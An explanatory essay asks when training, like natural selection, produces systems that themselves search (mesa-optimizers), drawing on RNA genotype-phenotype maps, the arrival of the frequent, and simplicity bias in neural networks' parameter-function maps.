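# When does selection on outputs produce inner optimizers? Genotype–phenotype maps, neutral drift and learned search

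## What does it mean for one search to produce another?

Natural selection and the training of a neural network are both search processes. Each repeatedly changes a system and favours the changes that improve a score, which depends on what the system does and not on how it does it. Much of what natural selection has produced simply reacts to its surroundings, but some animals search too, by weighing up possible actions before they take one. Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) want to know when training, which is the outer search in this case, produces a network that also searches.

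A seedling bends toward light without carrying out a search. *Plant movements*, a 2026 review, describes how a young stem responds to blue light from one side. The tissue scatters and absorbs the light, so the lit side gets more of it than the shaded side. Light-sensitive proteins called phototropins are therefore more active on the lit side, which leads to more of the growth hormone auxin on the shaded side. Cells on the shaded side then lengthen more, and the stem bends toward the light. Selection tuned this chain of reactions over many generations, and each seedling carries it out without comparing one direction of growth with another.

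A mouse in a maze, by contrast, sometimes stops at a junction and turns its head back and forth. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error and interpret it as the mouse considering its options. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021), mice do this mainly when the choice is hard, such as early in learning or after the rewards have changed, and stop once a routine like "always turn left at this cue" is enough. Recordings from monkeys give more direct evidence of the mechanism. Researchers trained monkeys to steer a cursor through a maze, in an experiment that *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026) recreates in simulation. Before the cursor moved, separate groups of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex represented several future moves at once.

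A brain can hold a sequence of moves without having compared it with others, so even this does not prove a search. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026) describes planning as using a predictive model of the environment to evaluate and select actions, and notes that behaviour which looks like planning can come from other strategies in the same brain, such as repeating what the animal did last time.

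### Optimized for, or optimizing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the definition that most of the later discussion uses. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The seedling is not an optimizer by this definition, because it has no set of options, does no searching, and contains no representation of what makes a bend good.

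A learning algorithm meets the definition because it searches through possible settings of a network for ones that score well. A network that predicted the results of several plans and picked the best would also meet it. If training produced such a network, one optimizer would have produced another. Hubinger and colleagues call the first the base optimizer and the second the mesa-optimizer, using *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*. A mesa-optimizer is also called an inner optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose is its inner objective, which may differ from the score that the outer search used. The inner optimizer is the network itself, when the algorithm it runs is a search, rather than a small agent somewhere inside it.

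*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses a bottle cap to illustrate the difference between optimizing and being optimized. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, by going through possible tools for one that would hold water.

The bottle cap example comes from *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan 2018), which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan concluded that a good definition of optimization should refer to the algorithm inside the system, and ideally let someone check for optimization without running the system. The example counts against a definition on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. The cap is an optimizer on that definition, and Filan's liver optimizes Filan's bank balance, because without a working liver Filan would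 be dead and earning nothing, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise the balance further. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing the bank balance.

Nobody has quite supplied such a definition. Filan wrote in a later review that he knew of none, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer". Their own definition works well in extreme cases, excluding a bottle cap and including a chess program that examines possible moves. It is much less clear what should count as an "explicitly represented" objective in a network whose designers never wrote one down. Their concern is systems that pursue a coherent goal, and they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

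Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to introduce their terms: plants carry out heuristics (rules of thumb) that selection chose in advance, while human brains also search. In a footnote, they say that they do not expect the analogy to "live up to intense scrutiny", and offer it as an evocative picture and, to some extent, an existence proof. The example has since appeared in textbooks, including *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). An existence proof shows only that an outer search can produce a planner, not how often this should happen or whether the methods that train networks would do it. Evolution also does not fit the definition of an optimizer neatly, because nothing in nature stores a fitness function for selection to use. A forum essay, *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, compares evolution with the definition and calls for much more care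 with the analogy. Calling evolution an outer search is a weaker claim than calling it an optimizer, because it requires only that evolution selects among systems by how well they do.

### Would behaviour be enough?

Some researchers think that goals are a matter of behaviour, and that there is no need to look inside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. In their example a mouse stands between two spots, one of which holds cheese, and walks toward the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how goal-directed the mouse is, one imagines a family of model mice that all go after cheese and differ only in how reliably they do so. One then finds the model that best predicts the real mouse, and works out how much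 better it predicts than a coin toss:

$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

Here *s* is the position of the cheese, *d* is the direction in which the mouse walks, and π<sub>β</sub> is the probability that a model mouse with reliability β walks that way. The mouse's moves have an average log-probability of −0.50 under the best model and −0.69 under the coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum when there are two possible moves, and one that moved at random would score zero. We can calculate the score from the cheese's position and the mouse's moves without knowing anything about its brain.

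A measure like this depends on what the observer decides to measure. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether a system is an agent depends on arbitrary choices, including where one draws the boundary around it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that looking inside the system helps. They argue that, whatever the method, it is hard to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain number of minutes.

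That is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to say exactly which goal a system has, but it matters less for whether the system runs a search, which is the first question here. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP why he chose a definition based on a system's internals. A model that searches and a model that uses a bundle of heuristics can behave identically throughout training and then differently in a new situation. While they behave alike, anything that makes training favor one over the other must act on their internals, so estimating how likely training is to produce the searching model requires knowing what such a model looks like inside.

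MacDermott and colleagues accept some of this. They acknowledge that two almost identical patterns of behaviour can get very different scores on their measure. They think reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might avoid the problem, though they judged it less practical at the time. Others have since begun to combine behavioural tests with inspection of a network's internals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid mazes and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They also decoded a coarse map of the maze and some of the model's upcoming moves from its internal activity. They conclude that behavioural tests need this kind of inspection alongside them.

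### From genotype to fitness, and from weights to loss

Comparing evolution with training requires a few terms from each side. An organism's genotype is the genetic information it carries, and its phenotype is the set of traits this information produces, from the shape of a molecule to the behaviour of an animal. A mutation is a random change in the genotype. Fitness measures how many offspring a variant tends to leave. Drift is change by luck, in which some variants become common only because their carriers happened to reproduce more than others. In a population of *N* individuals that reproduce asexually, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a one in *N* chance of eventually spreading to all of them.

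Schaper and Louis (2014) emphasise in *The arrival of the frequent* that mutations change the genotype while selection works on the phenotype. The genotype–phenotype map is the rule that connects the two. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that biologists can define such a map at any scale, from how an RNA molecule folds to how a set of genes produces a body plan. There are typically far more genotypes than phenotypes, so many mutations don't change the phenotype.

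A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its loss measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

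Neural networks have a counterpart to the genotype–phenotype map, called the parameter–function map. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define it as the rule that takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the function *f*<sub>θ</sub> that the network computes. A function here is the full list of which output goes with which input, and doesn't include how the network gets from one to the other.

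Both processes can then be laid out as a chain of four stages:

| Stage | Evolution | Network training |
|---|---|---|
| What the outer search changes | Genotype | Weights |
| What turns that into a result | Development | Internal algorithm |
| The result | Phenotype | Input-output function |
| The score | Fitness | Loss |

The match is loosest in the second row. Development builds a body over time, while a network runs its algorithm afresh on every input, and an animal's ability to plan is a product of development. But in both columns the score depends on the result. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, even if they implement different algorithms, unless the designers add a penalty on the weights themselves. Whether a network is an inner optimizer depends entirely on which algorithm it runs.

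### Same answers, different algorithms

Suppose the task is to get out of a maze, and the training set consists of ten mazes. One network might become a lookup table that matches the current maze to one of ten stored mazes and returns the route stored with it. Another might become a path-finding program that marks every square one step from the entrance, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit, and then returns the shortest route. The two networks give the same ten answers and have the same loss, but only the path-finder is an optimizer. Its options are the possible routes, and its objective is to reach the exit in the fewest steps.

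An eleventh maze would distinguish the table from the path-finder, because the table has no entry for it. (This is one reason why Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour search.) But such a test is not always possible. A five-by-five grid in which each square is either open or blocked has 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, possible layouts. Someone could run the path-finder on every one and store the results in a table. The table and the path-finder would then compute exactly the same function, so any behavioural measure would give them the same score. The table would still not be searching, because all the searching happened when its maker filled it in.

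Two real networks can also produce identical outputs and differ inside, even when neither of them searches. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from stochastic gradient descent with the picture as its target. The networks are simple enough that each neuron's contribution can be drawn as an image, so the researchers could compare their insides directly. The evolved network was close to modular, with separate parts for separate features, while the trained one had split single features into disconnected pieces and tangled them with others.

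Examining a network's internal workings may not reveal which algorithm it runs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested the standard methods for explaining those workings and found that they do not lead to a unique explanation, because several different algorithms could fit the internal states of the same network. A table and a path-finder are probably different enough to tell apart despite this problem. But if a large network mixes stored answers with some search, there may be no clear answer as to which it is.

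While the table and the path-finder give the same outputs, they get the same score, so something else must determine which one the outer search produces. In any outer search, one factor is which algorithms arise in the first place. Schaper and Louis make this point about evolution, where even the fittest variant cannot take over a population in which it never arises. The other factor is which algorithms the search keeps among those that arise and score equally well.

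## How does the genotype–phenotype map limit what selection can choose from?

Which variants arise, and how often, depends on the genotype–phenotype map. Biologists have studied this map most closely in RNA, a chain molecule built from four chemical letters (A, C, G and U). Some letters bond with others, so the chain folds back on itself, and the resulting pattern of bonds is called its secondary structure. The sequence of letters is the genotype and the structure is the phenotype. RNA is a good test case because its structure strongly affects what it does in a cell, and because computers can quickly predict the structure of short sequences.

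### Many sequences, few structures

Schaper and Louis folded all 4<sup>20</sup> (about 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>) possible sequences of 20 letters and found only 11,219 structures. On average, about 100 million sequences fold into each structure, but the number varies enormously. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) put the difference between the most common structure and the rarest at ten orders of magnitude. For sequences of 100 letters, the estimate is over 50 orders of magnitude. A phenotype's frequency is the share of all genotypes that produce it, so a random sequence is likely to fold into a high-frequency structure.

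Sequences that share a structure can have very different neighbours. A 20-letter sequence has 60 single-mutation neighbours, since each letter can mutate into three others, so it can reach at most 60 other structures in one mutation. But one of the most common structures has a neutral network (a set of sequences with the same structure, connected by single mutations) of 460,557,583 sequences, which together are one mutation away from 8,638 other structures. The structures a mutation can produce therefore depend on where in the network the population is. The remaining 2,580 structures are not one mutation away from any sequence in the network, even though some of them are common overall.

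Many other maps show similar patterns. Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020), in *From genotypes to organisms*, review models of protein folding, gene regulation and metabolism, and describe the very unequal number of genotypes per phenotype as one of the most striking properties that such maps share. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports unequal phenotype frequencies in all three physical maps it covers: RNA folding, protein folding on a grid and self-assembling tiles. According to Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues (2018), in *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects*, common phenotypes, which also tend to be simple, are usually one mutation away from each other, so a population can move among them quickly. With few exceptions, though, researchers have worked through whole maps only where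 a computer can calculate the phenotype, which rules out animal development.

### How long does a rare structure take to appear?

Schaper and Louis used the Wright–Fisher model, a standard population model, to find out how unequal frequencies affect an evolving population. The model has a fixed population of *N* individuals that reproduce asexually, each carrying a sequence of *L* letters. In each generation, it draws *N* parents at random, with fitter individuals more likely to be drawn. The same individual can be drawn more than once. Each draw produces one offspring, and each letter of the offspring's sequence mutates with probability *μ*.

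Suppose that every individual in a population starts with structure *q* and that all other structures are lethal, so the population can only drift among sequences that fold into *q*. The time until a mutation first produces structure *p* depends mainly on φ, the probability that a single random mutation turns a sequence that folds into *q* into one that folds into *p*, averaged over all the sequences in *q*'s neutral set. In RNA, φ is roughly proportional to the phenotype frequency of *p*, so structures that are common overall are usually common among the neighbours of *q* too.

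Each generation has *NL* letters, each of which mutates with probability *μ*, so there are *NLμ* mutations on average. A fraction φ of these produce *p*. The chance that *p* has still not appeared after *T* generations is therefore about e<sup>−*NLμφT*</sup>. Setting this to one half gives the median discovery time, by which *p* has appeared in half of all runs:

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{N L \mu \varphi}$$

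A population of 100 individuals with 20 letters each and a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 per letter has one mutation every 50 generations on average. Whatever the fitness of *p*, the median time to discover it is about 35,000 generations if one mutation in a thousand leads to it, and about 35 million if only one in a million does.

The formula assumes that mutations are rare enough to ignore two in the same offspring, and that the population's neighbours are typical of the whole neutral set. The second assumption is reasonable when *NLμ* is well above 1, because the population then spreads over many different sequences. When *NLμ* is far below 1, nearly everyone carries the same sequence, so extra individuals mostly try the same neighbours again, and the population reaches new ones only after drift carries it to a different sequence. If such a population is much larger than *L*, the average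 number of neutral neighbours per sequence replaces *N* in the formula. That number cannot exceed 60 for a 20-letter molecule, so a million nearly identical individuals find new structures no faster than the original formula predicts for 60.

Between these extremes, Schaper and Louis multiply *N* by a correction factor that they fit to simulations. With the population size and mutation rate of the example above, the factor was 0.07, which raises the discovery time from 35,000 generations to about half a million. The factor was lower than their theory predicted because similar RNA sequences have similar neighbours, so a population has to drift further to find new structures. Even after the correction, structures with similar values of φ could differ about tenfold in discovery time. When φ is zero, the formula gives no finite time, and *p* requires a double mutation. But when φ was above zero,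 halving it roughly doubled the discovery time, whether the population was varied or nearly uniform.

In the simulation that gave this factor, the population explored the network of 460 million sequences for 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> generations. The most common structures one mutation away from the network typically appeared within about 1,000 generations, but over 42% of all such structures had not appeared by the end. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than 10<sup>13</sup> generations.

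### When the fitter structure loses

Schaper and Louis then tested which of two 12-letter RNA structures would take over a population. The population started on a neutral network of 1,932 sequences, from which a single mutation could lead to either structure, both fitter than the starting one. φ was 0.067 for the common structure and 0.0015 for the rare one, about 45 times less. No single mutation led from one to the other, so a population that settled on one could not easily leave it. In each run, 1,000 individuals evolved until one of the two structures fixed (took over the population). The common structure was 0.2% fitter than the starting one. The rare structure's advantage was at least as large, and in some runs many times larger.

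The common structure usually fixed, even when the rare one was much fitter. Schaper's doctoral thesis, *On the significance of neutral spaces in adaptive evolution* (2012), analyses the same contest in more detail and shows why. The common structure was one mutation away from 77% of the starting sequences, and the rare one from only 4%, so the common one often took over before the rare one had appeared. Making the rare structure fitter did not help it appear in time, while making the common structure fitter let it take over sooner and so reduced the rare one's chances. Schaper and Louis call this effect the "arrival of the frequent".

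An earlier model by the biologists Yampolsky and Stoltzfus, which leaves out neutral networks, gives the odds that the rare structure beats the common one:

$$\text{odds} \approx \frac{\varphi_{\text{rare}}\, s_{\text{rare}}}{\varphi_{\text{common}}\, s_{\text{common}}}$$

Here *s* is a structure's fitness advantage over the starting one. The rare structure would need about 45 times the common one's advantage to win half the time. With ten times the advantage, it would win about 18% of the time.

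Fitness can have even less influence than this suggests. Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*, found that new structures tend to arrive in bursts. A rare structure cannot appear until drift carries the population to one of the few sequences next to it. Mutation then produces it repeatedly until drift carries the population away. In a population of 1,000, they calculate that a typical burst contains about 78 mutants with the new structure. By their formula, a structure with a 5% advantage would fix during such a burst about 88% of the time, and doubling its advantage would raise this only to 93%. Which structure fixes therefore depends mostly on which burst comes first. In their simulations, raising a structure's advantage roughly a hundredfold made it fix 62 times sooner when mutants arrived at a steady average rate, but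 only 2.6 times sooner on the RNA map.

Another effect, called survival of the flattest, works against rare structures. At high mutation rates, a population can lose a fit structure it has already found because too many offspring mutate into something else. A less fit structure can then win if it is more robust, meaning that more of its mutations leave the structure unchanged. In the 12-letter contest, 41% of mutations preserved the common structure, against 20% for the rare one. If each letter mutates with a probability of 1 in 100, about 11% of offspring carry a mutation, so the rare structure loses about 9% of its offspring each generation and the common one loses about 7%. This difference is enough to cancel a fitness advantage of 2%. In Schaper's simulations, populations with high mutation rates usually discovered the rare structure, but it did not fix unless its advantage was very large.

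Survival of the flattest requires both structures to be present and a high mutation rate, whereas the arrival of the frequent happens because one structure is missing, and is strongest when mutations are rare.

### Would a larger population or more time be enough?

Many evolutionary biologists have held that selection is the ultimate cause of any meaningful change over long periods. One argument, summarised by Manrubia and colleagues, is that a fitter phenotype outgrows its rivals exponentially, so a difference in fitness soon outweighs any difference in how often the phenotypes arise. One can also argue that many natural populations are huge and have been evolving for a very long time, so rare phenotypes should arise in them too.

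The simulations partly support this objection. Discovery times fall as populations grow and mutation rates rise, and in the 12-letter contest populations with high mutation rates found the rare structure regularly. The population that missed 42% of its neighbours had only 100 individuals. By the formula, a billion individuals with the same mutation rate, spread over the whole network, would find even the rarest neighbour within about 100,000 generations. The 20-letter result is therefore weak evidence about large microbial populations. But for vertebrates, Martin and colleagues cite estimates of population sizes and mutation rates which imply that *NLμ* is below 1 for any gene of up to 1,000 letters. In that range, extra individuals help much less.

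The objection is weaker for longer molecules. If frequencies span 50 orders of magnitude, a population a billion times larger makes up for at most nine of them. Waiting ten times as long likewise only brings structures ten times rarer within reach. The environment may also change before a rare structure appears, and the structure may no longer be an advantage.

Dingle and colleagues compared these expectations with natural RNA. They folded random sequences and natural ones from a large database of RNA that does not code for proteins, then grouped the results into broad shapes. At a length of 126 letters, about 10<sup>12</sup> shapes are possible, but the natural molecules had only 68. All 68 turned up among a million random sequences, out of 7 × 10<sup>75</sup> possible sequences. Across six lengths, random sampling found 224 of the 225 natural shapes. How often each shape appeared in the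 random samples also correlated with how common it was in the database, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95.

Random sampling ignores fitness, so this match would be a strange coincidence if selection could have chosen from all possible shapes. Selection could still have refined the details that these broad shapes leave out, and Dingle and colleagues think it did. The database may also over-represent the molecules that interest researchers most, as it seems to with transfer RNA, which helps cells build proteins. Missing the rare shapes may not have reduced fitness much. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that common structures can still be reasonably fit, because small differences in structure may make little difference to function.

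### From molecules to designs that search

*Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* cites the biologist Andreas Wagner's suggestion that results like these could apply wherever genotypes are sequences of discrete letters. But the development that gives an animal its ability to plan is far more complicated than folding. In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) looked for the effect in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins used in *The Blind Watchmaker* to show the power of selection. A biomorph's genotype is a list of nine whole numbers, which a simple growth rule turns into a drawing.

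In a contest between two biomorph drawings, set up like the one in RNA, φ was 0.0097 for the common drawing and 0.00019 for the rare one. The common drawing usually fixed first, even when the rare one was fitter. Selection still mattered, because it is why either drawing took over. Biomorphs are only a toy model of development, but they show that the effect does not depend on the physics of folding.

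The same reasoning applies to inner optimizers. Suppose the path-finder in the earlier maze example scored higher than the lookup table instead of equalling it. It could still lose if small changes to the existing system rarely produce a path-finder but often produce a slightly better set of rules of thumb. The rules could take over first, and the path-finder might then be harder to reach. Conversely, if designs that search were more common, they could take over even when a rarer set of rules would have scored higher. So the chance of getting an inner optimizer depends partly on how many of the nearby genotypes, or settings of the weights, implement one. The formula for *T* does not carry over directly to gradient descent, which does not rely on random mutations.

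## Why do random changes favour simple outcomes, and do neural networks share the bias?

The RNA structures that random sequences produce most often also tend to be simple. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain why using the example of a monkey at a typewriter. A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with *M* keys produces any particular text of *N* characters with probability 1/*M*<sup>*N*</sup>. For the 1,000-digit string 010101… this is 1/*M*<sup>1000</sup>. Suppose instead that the monkey types into a computer, which runs the text as a program. The program *print "01" 500 times;* has 21 characters and prints the same 1,000 digits, so the string appears with probability about 1/*M*<sup>21</sup>. A string of 1,000 digits with no pattern is hardly more likely to appear than before, because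 no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself.

Mutation changes the phenotype only by changing the genotype, so it is more like typing programs at random than typing outputs at random. If a phenotype repeats the same part many times, a short stretch of the genotype can specify that part, and the rest of the genotype can vary without changing the phenotype. Many genotypes therefore produce that phenotype, and random changes often produce one of them.

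### How common can a complex output be?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it, usually measured in bits. The alternating string has low complexity, while the results of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Switching to another programming language changes the figure by at most a fixed amount, whatever the output. In the 1970s Leonid Levin completed a proof that a general-purpose computer running random programs produces an output of complexity *K* with a probability of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, give or take a constant factor, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability.

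A folding molecule is not a general-purpose computer, so this theorem does not cover it. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version that applies to many simpler maps. Suppose that someone knows a map's rule. They can apply it to every possible input, count how often each output appears, and give every output a label, with the shortest labels for the most common outputs. An output with probability *P* needs a label of about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*) bits, so one that appears once in 1,000 draws needs about 10. The rule and the label together are enough to reproduce the output. If the rule is short, a common output therefore has a short description, and a complex output cannot be common:

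$$P(p) \le 2^{-aK(p)-b}$$

Here *P*(*p*) is the probability that a random input gives output *p*, which for a genotype–phenotype map is the phenotype frequency. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the output. If *a* is 1, adding 20 bits of complexity lowers the limit about a millionfold. *K*(*p*) is an estimate of the output's Kolmogorov complexity, which no general method can calculate exactly. A common way to estimate it is to measure how far a standard compression algorithm can shrink a description of the output. The derivation also leaves some terms unknown, which *a* and *b* are meant to account for, so the formula is an approximation that needs testing on each kind of map.

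It also requires the rule to be short compared with the outputs, or the complexity of an output could come from the rule. There must be many possible outputs, and many more inputs than outputs. The map must be nonlinear, because a linear one cannot favour any output. The map also should not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a compression algorithm cannot distinguish from random digits although a short program can print them.

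Dingle and colleagues showed that when the rule is not short, a map can be heavily biased without being biased toward simplicity. They multiplied strings of 32 bits by a 32-by-32 grid of randomly chosen 1s and −1s, and recorded which of the 32 results were negative. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for over half of the inputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. Which outputs were common depended on the 1,024 random numbers in the grid. When they built the grid by repeating one simple row, shifted by one place each time, the common outputs were simple.

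The formula gives only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can also be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are not simple, so these outputs account for few draws. Complex outputs can still make up most draws even if each one is rare, because there are far more of them than simple outputs.

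### Seventeen shapes out of thirteen million

Johnston and colleagues tested how strong the bias is under selection by evolving shapes made of square tiles, a simple model of how proteins join into larger complexes. Each genome describes 16 kinds of tile by giving every edge a six-bit number, and edges with matching numbers stick together. The shape starts from one tile and grows until no other tile fits. Shapes made of exactly 16 tiles were the fittest, and all 13,079,255 of them were equally fit.

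Seventeen of these shapes, just over a millionth of the total, look the same after a quarter turn, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. A shape with four identical quarters can use the same few kinds of tile in each quarter, so only a few edges need particular numbers. Each additional edge that needs a particular number divides the number of genomes that can produce the shape by 64.

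The researchers also drew 100 million genomes at random, without selection. A 16-block shape's frequency in this sample closely predicted how often it took over in the evolutionary runs. The bias toward simple shapes persisted when they changed the mutation rate and when they gave every shape a random fitness. Selection explains why the evolved shapes had 16 blocks, but it cannot explain why so many were symmetric. The symmetry comes from the arrival of the frequent, since symmetric shapes turned up more often and so had more chances to take over.

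Natural proteins show a similar pattern. Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 protein complexes from a public database of structures. Among complexes of six subunits, the most common arrangements needed few kinds of binding surface and were much more symmetric than the full set of possible arrangements. The relationship between frequency and complexity closely resembled the one for tiles, though the researchers think the closeness of the match is partly due to chance. The protein evidence is weaker than the simulation because symmetric complexes might also work better, and nobody can rerun protein evolution with every arrangement equally fit.

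For RNA, the comparison with random sequences is more direct. At a length of 30 letters, about 3 million structures are possible, but only 17,603 appeared in a database of natural RNA. Most of these had short descriptions, and their frequencies in the database correlated with their frequencies among random sequences, with a coefficient of 0.71.

The same study also looked at a phenotype other than shape, the rise and fall of one key molecule in a model of the chemical cycle that controls cell division in yeast. The researchers varied the model's 156 parameters at random and recorded when the molecule's level rose and fell. Simple patterns were the most common, and the pattern in real yeast was both the simplest and the most common. However, every random value was between a quarter of the natural value and twice that value. This weakens the result as evidence about evolution, because sampling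 around the natural values may have made the natural pattern more common.

Biomorphs, the branching drawings from the previous section, show how a growth rule can create the bias. Martin and colleagues generated the drawings for all 46,118,408 genotypes within a limited range of gene values, and found that the common drawings were simple. One of the nine genes sets the number of growth stages. With one stage, the rule draws a single vertical line. One other gene sets its length, and the remaining seven have no effect. Each of those seven can take seven values, so 7<sup>7</sup>, or 823,543, genotypes draw the same line. With more stages, more genes affect the drawing, so fewer can vary without changing it.

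### How much is left for selection?

Selection can still favour complex outcomes. In a comment on the symmetry paper, Ocklenburg and Mundorf pointed to the brain, where differences between the left and right sides can be useful. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) did not dispute this in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*. They wrote that complex and asymmetric structures are abundant at every scale in biology, and that in many cases the advantage of asymmetry is known. They also noted that the two halves of the brain differ much more in function than in anatomy.

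They think simple forms start with an advantage, which selection can overcome given enough time. They therefore expect early forms to be simpler than later ones, and random mutations to simplify a body more often than they complicate it. Their original paper cites studies of teeth and leaves in which mutations toward simpler forms were more likely.

The starting point also matters, because a mutation alters an existing organism. A complex phenotype may be easy to reach from a similar one. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* adapts the formula to use the complexity of the new phenotype given the old one, which is roughly the extra information needed to describe the new phenotype to somebody who already knows the old one.

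It is less clear whether the bias affects traits like an animal's ability to plan. Johnston and colleagues warn that their argument may fail for complex traits that many genes influence, because mutations may change such traits about equally in all directions. They think the bias matters most for how new variation first arises over long periods. So the bias may have little effect on small differences in how well animals plan, but it could still have affected which kinds of nervous system appeared.

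### Random weights usually give simple functions

A network's parameter–function map raises the same question as a genotype–phenotype map: which results are common when the input is random? The counterpart of phenotype frequency is the prior over functions, *P*(*f*), which is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function *f*:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

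Here *p*(θ) is the distribution over the weights, typically the one used to initialize a network before training. The term in front of it is 1 if the weights θ give the function *f* and 0 otherwise.

Valle Pérez and colleagues first applied the complexity formula to this map in 2018. They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possible functions. Among 10 billion random networks, some functions appeared again and again, whereas there would almost certainly have been no repeats if all functions were equally likely. According to a simple curve that fitted the results well, the most common function should appear in about 1.1% of draws. All the common functions had low complexity. In a larger network that sorted 1,000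 photographs into categories, the most common ways of labelling them were also simple.

This could help explain why networks generalize, that is, give good answers to inputs outside their training data. A large network can usually fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, most of which give useless answers elsewhere. Something must make training arrive at the useful ones, and researchers call this the network's inductive bias. A bias toward simple functions would help if the pattern in the data is simple.

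### Does training keep the bias?

Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, so its results might have little to do with *P*(*f*). Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent.) Imagine drawing random weights over and over, and keeping only the networks that get every training example right. The probability that one of these networks computes *f* is

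$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where *S* is the training set and *P*(*S*) is the probability that random weights fit it. For a function that does not fit, the probability is zero. All functions that fit have the same *P*(*S*), so the simplicity bias in *P*(*f*) carries over unchanged.

For each task, the researchers typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks with SGD from different random starting weights, and counted how often each function appeared. Drawing random weights until some fit the data would have taken far too long, so they estimated *P*(*f* | *S*) with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The functions that SGD found often were also likely under random sampling. This held for several kinds of network, several variants of SGD, and several tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits and judging film reviews. The researchers concluded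 that the inductive bias comes mainly from the parameter–function map and not from SGD, though settings such as the number of examples SGD uses per step made smaller differences.

This evidence is only a correlation. The bias toward simplicity is hard to change in most networks, so some other property might make them generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to change this bias. Their method depends on the activation function, the rule that turns the sum of a neuron's weighted inputs into its output. Many networks use ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The researchers replaced it with tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. With tanh, drawing the weights from a wider range makes complex functions more likely, while with ReLU it makes hardly any difference.

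They trained these networks on functions of seven yes-or-no variables, using 64 of the 128 possible inputs for training and the other 64 for testing. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any such training set, and choosing one at random does no better on the test than guessing. When the correct function was simple, networks that started with small weights did well, and those that started with weights eight times as large did much worse. Training usually arrived at functions simpler than the correct one when the starting weights were small, and at more complex ones when they were large. Both kinds of network did badly when the correct function was very complex.

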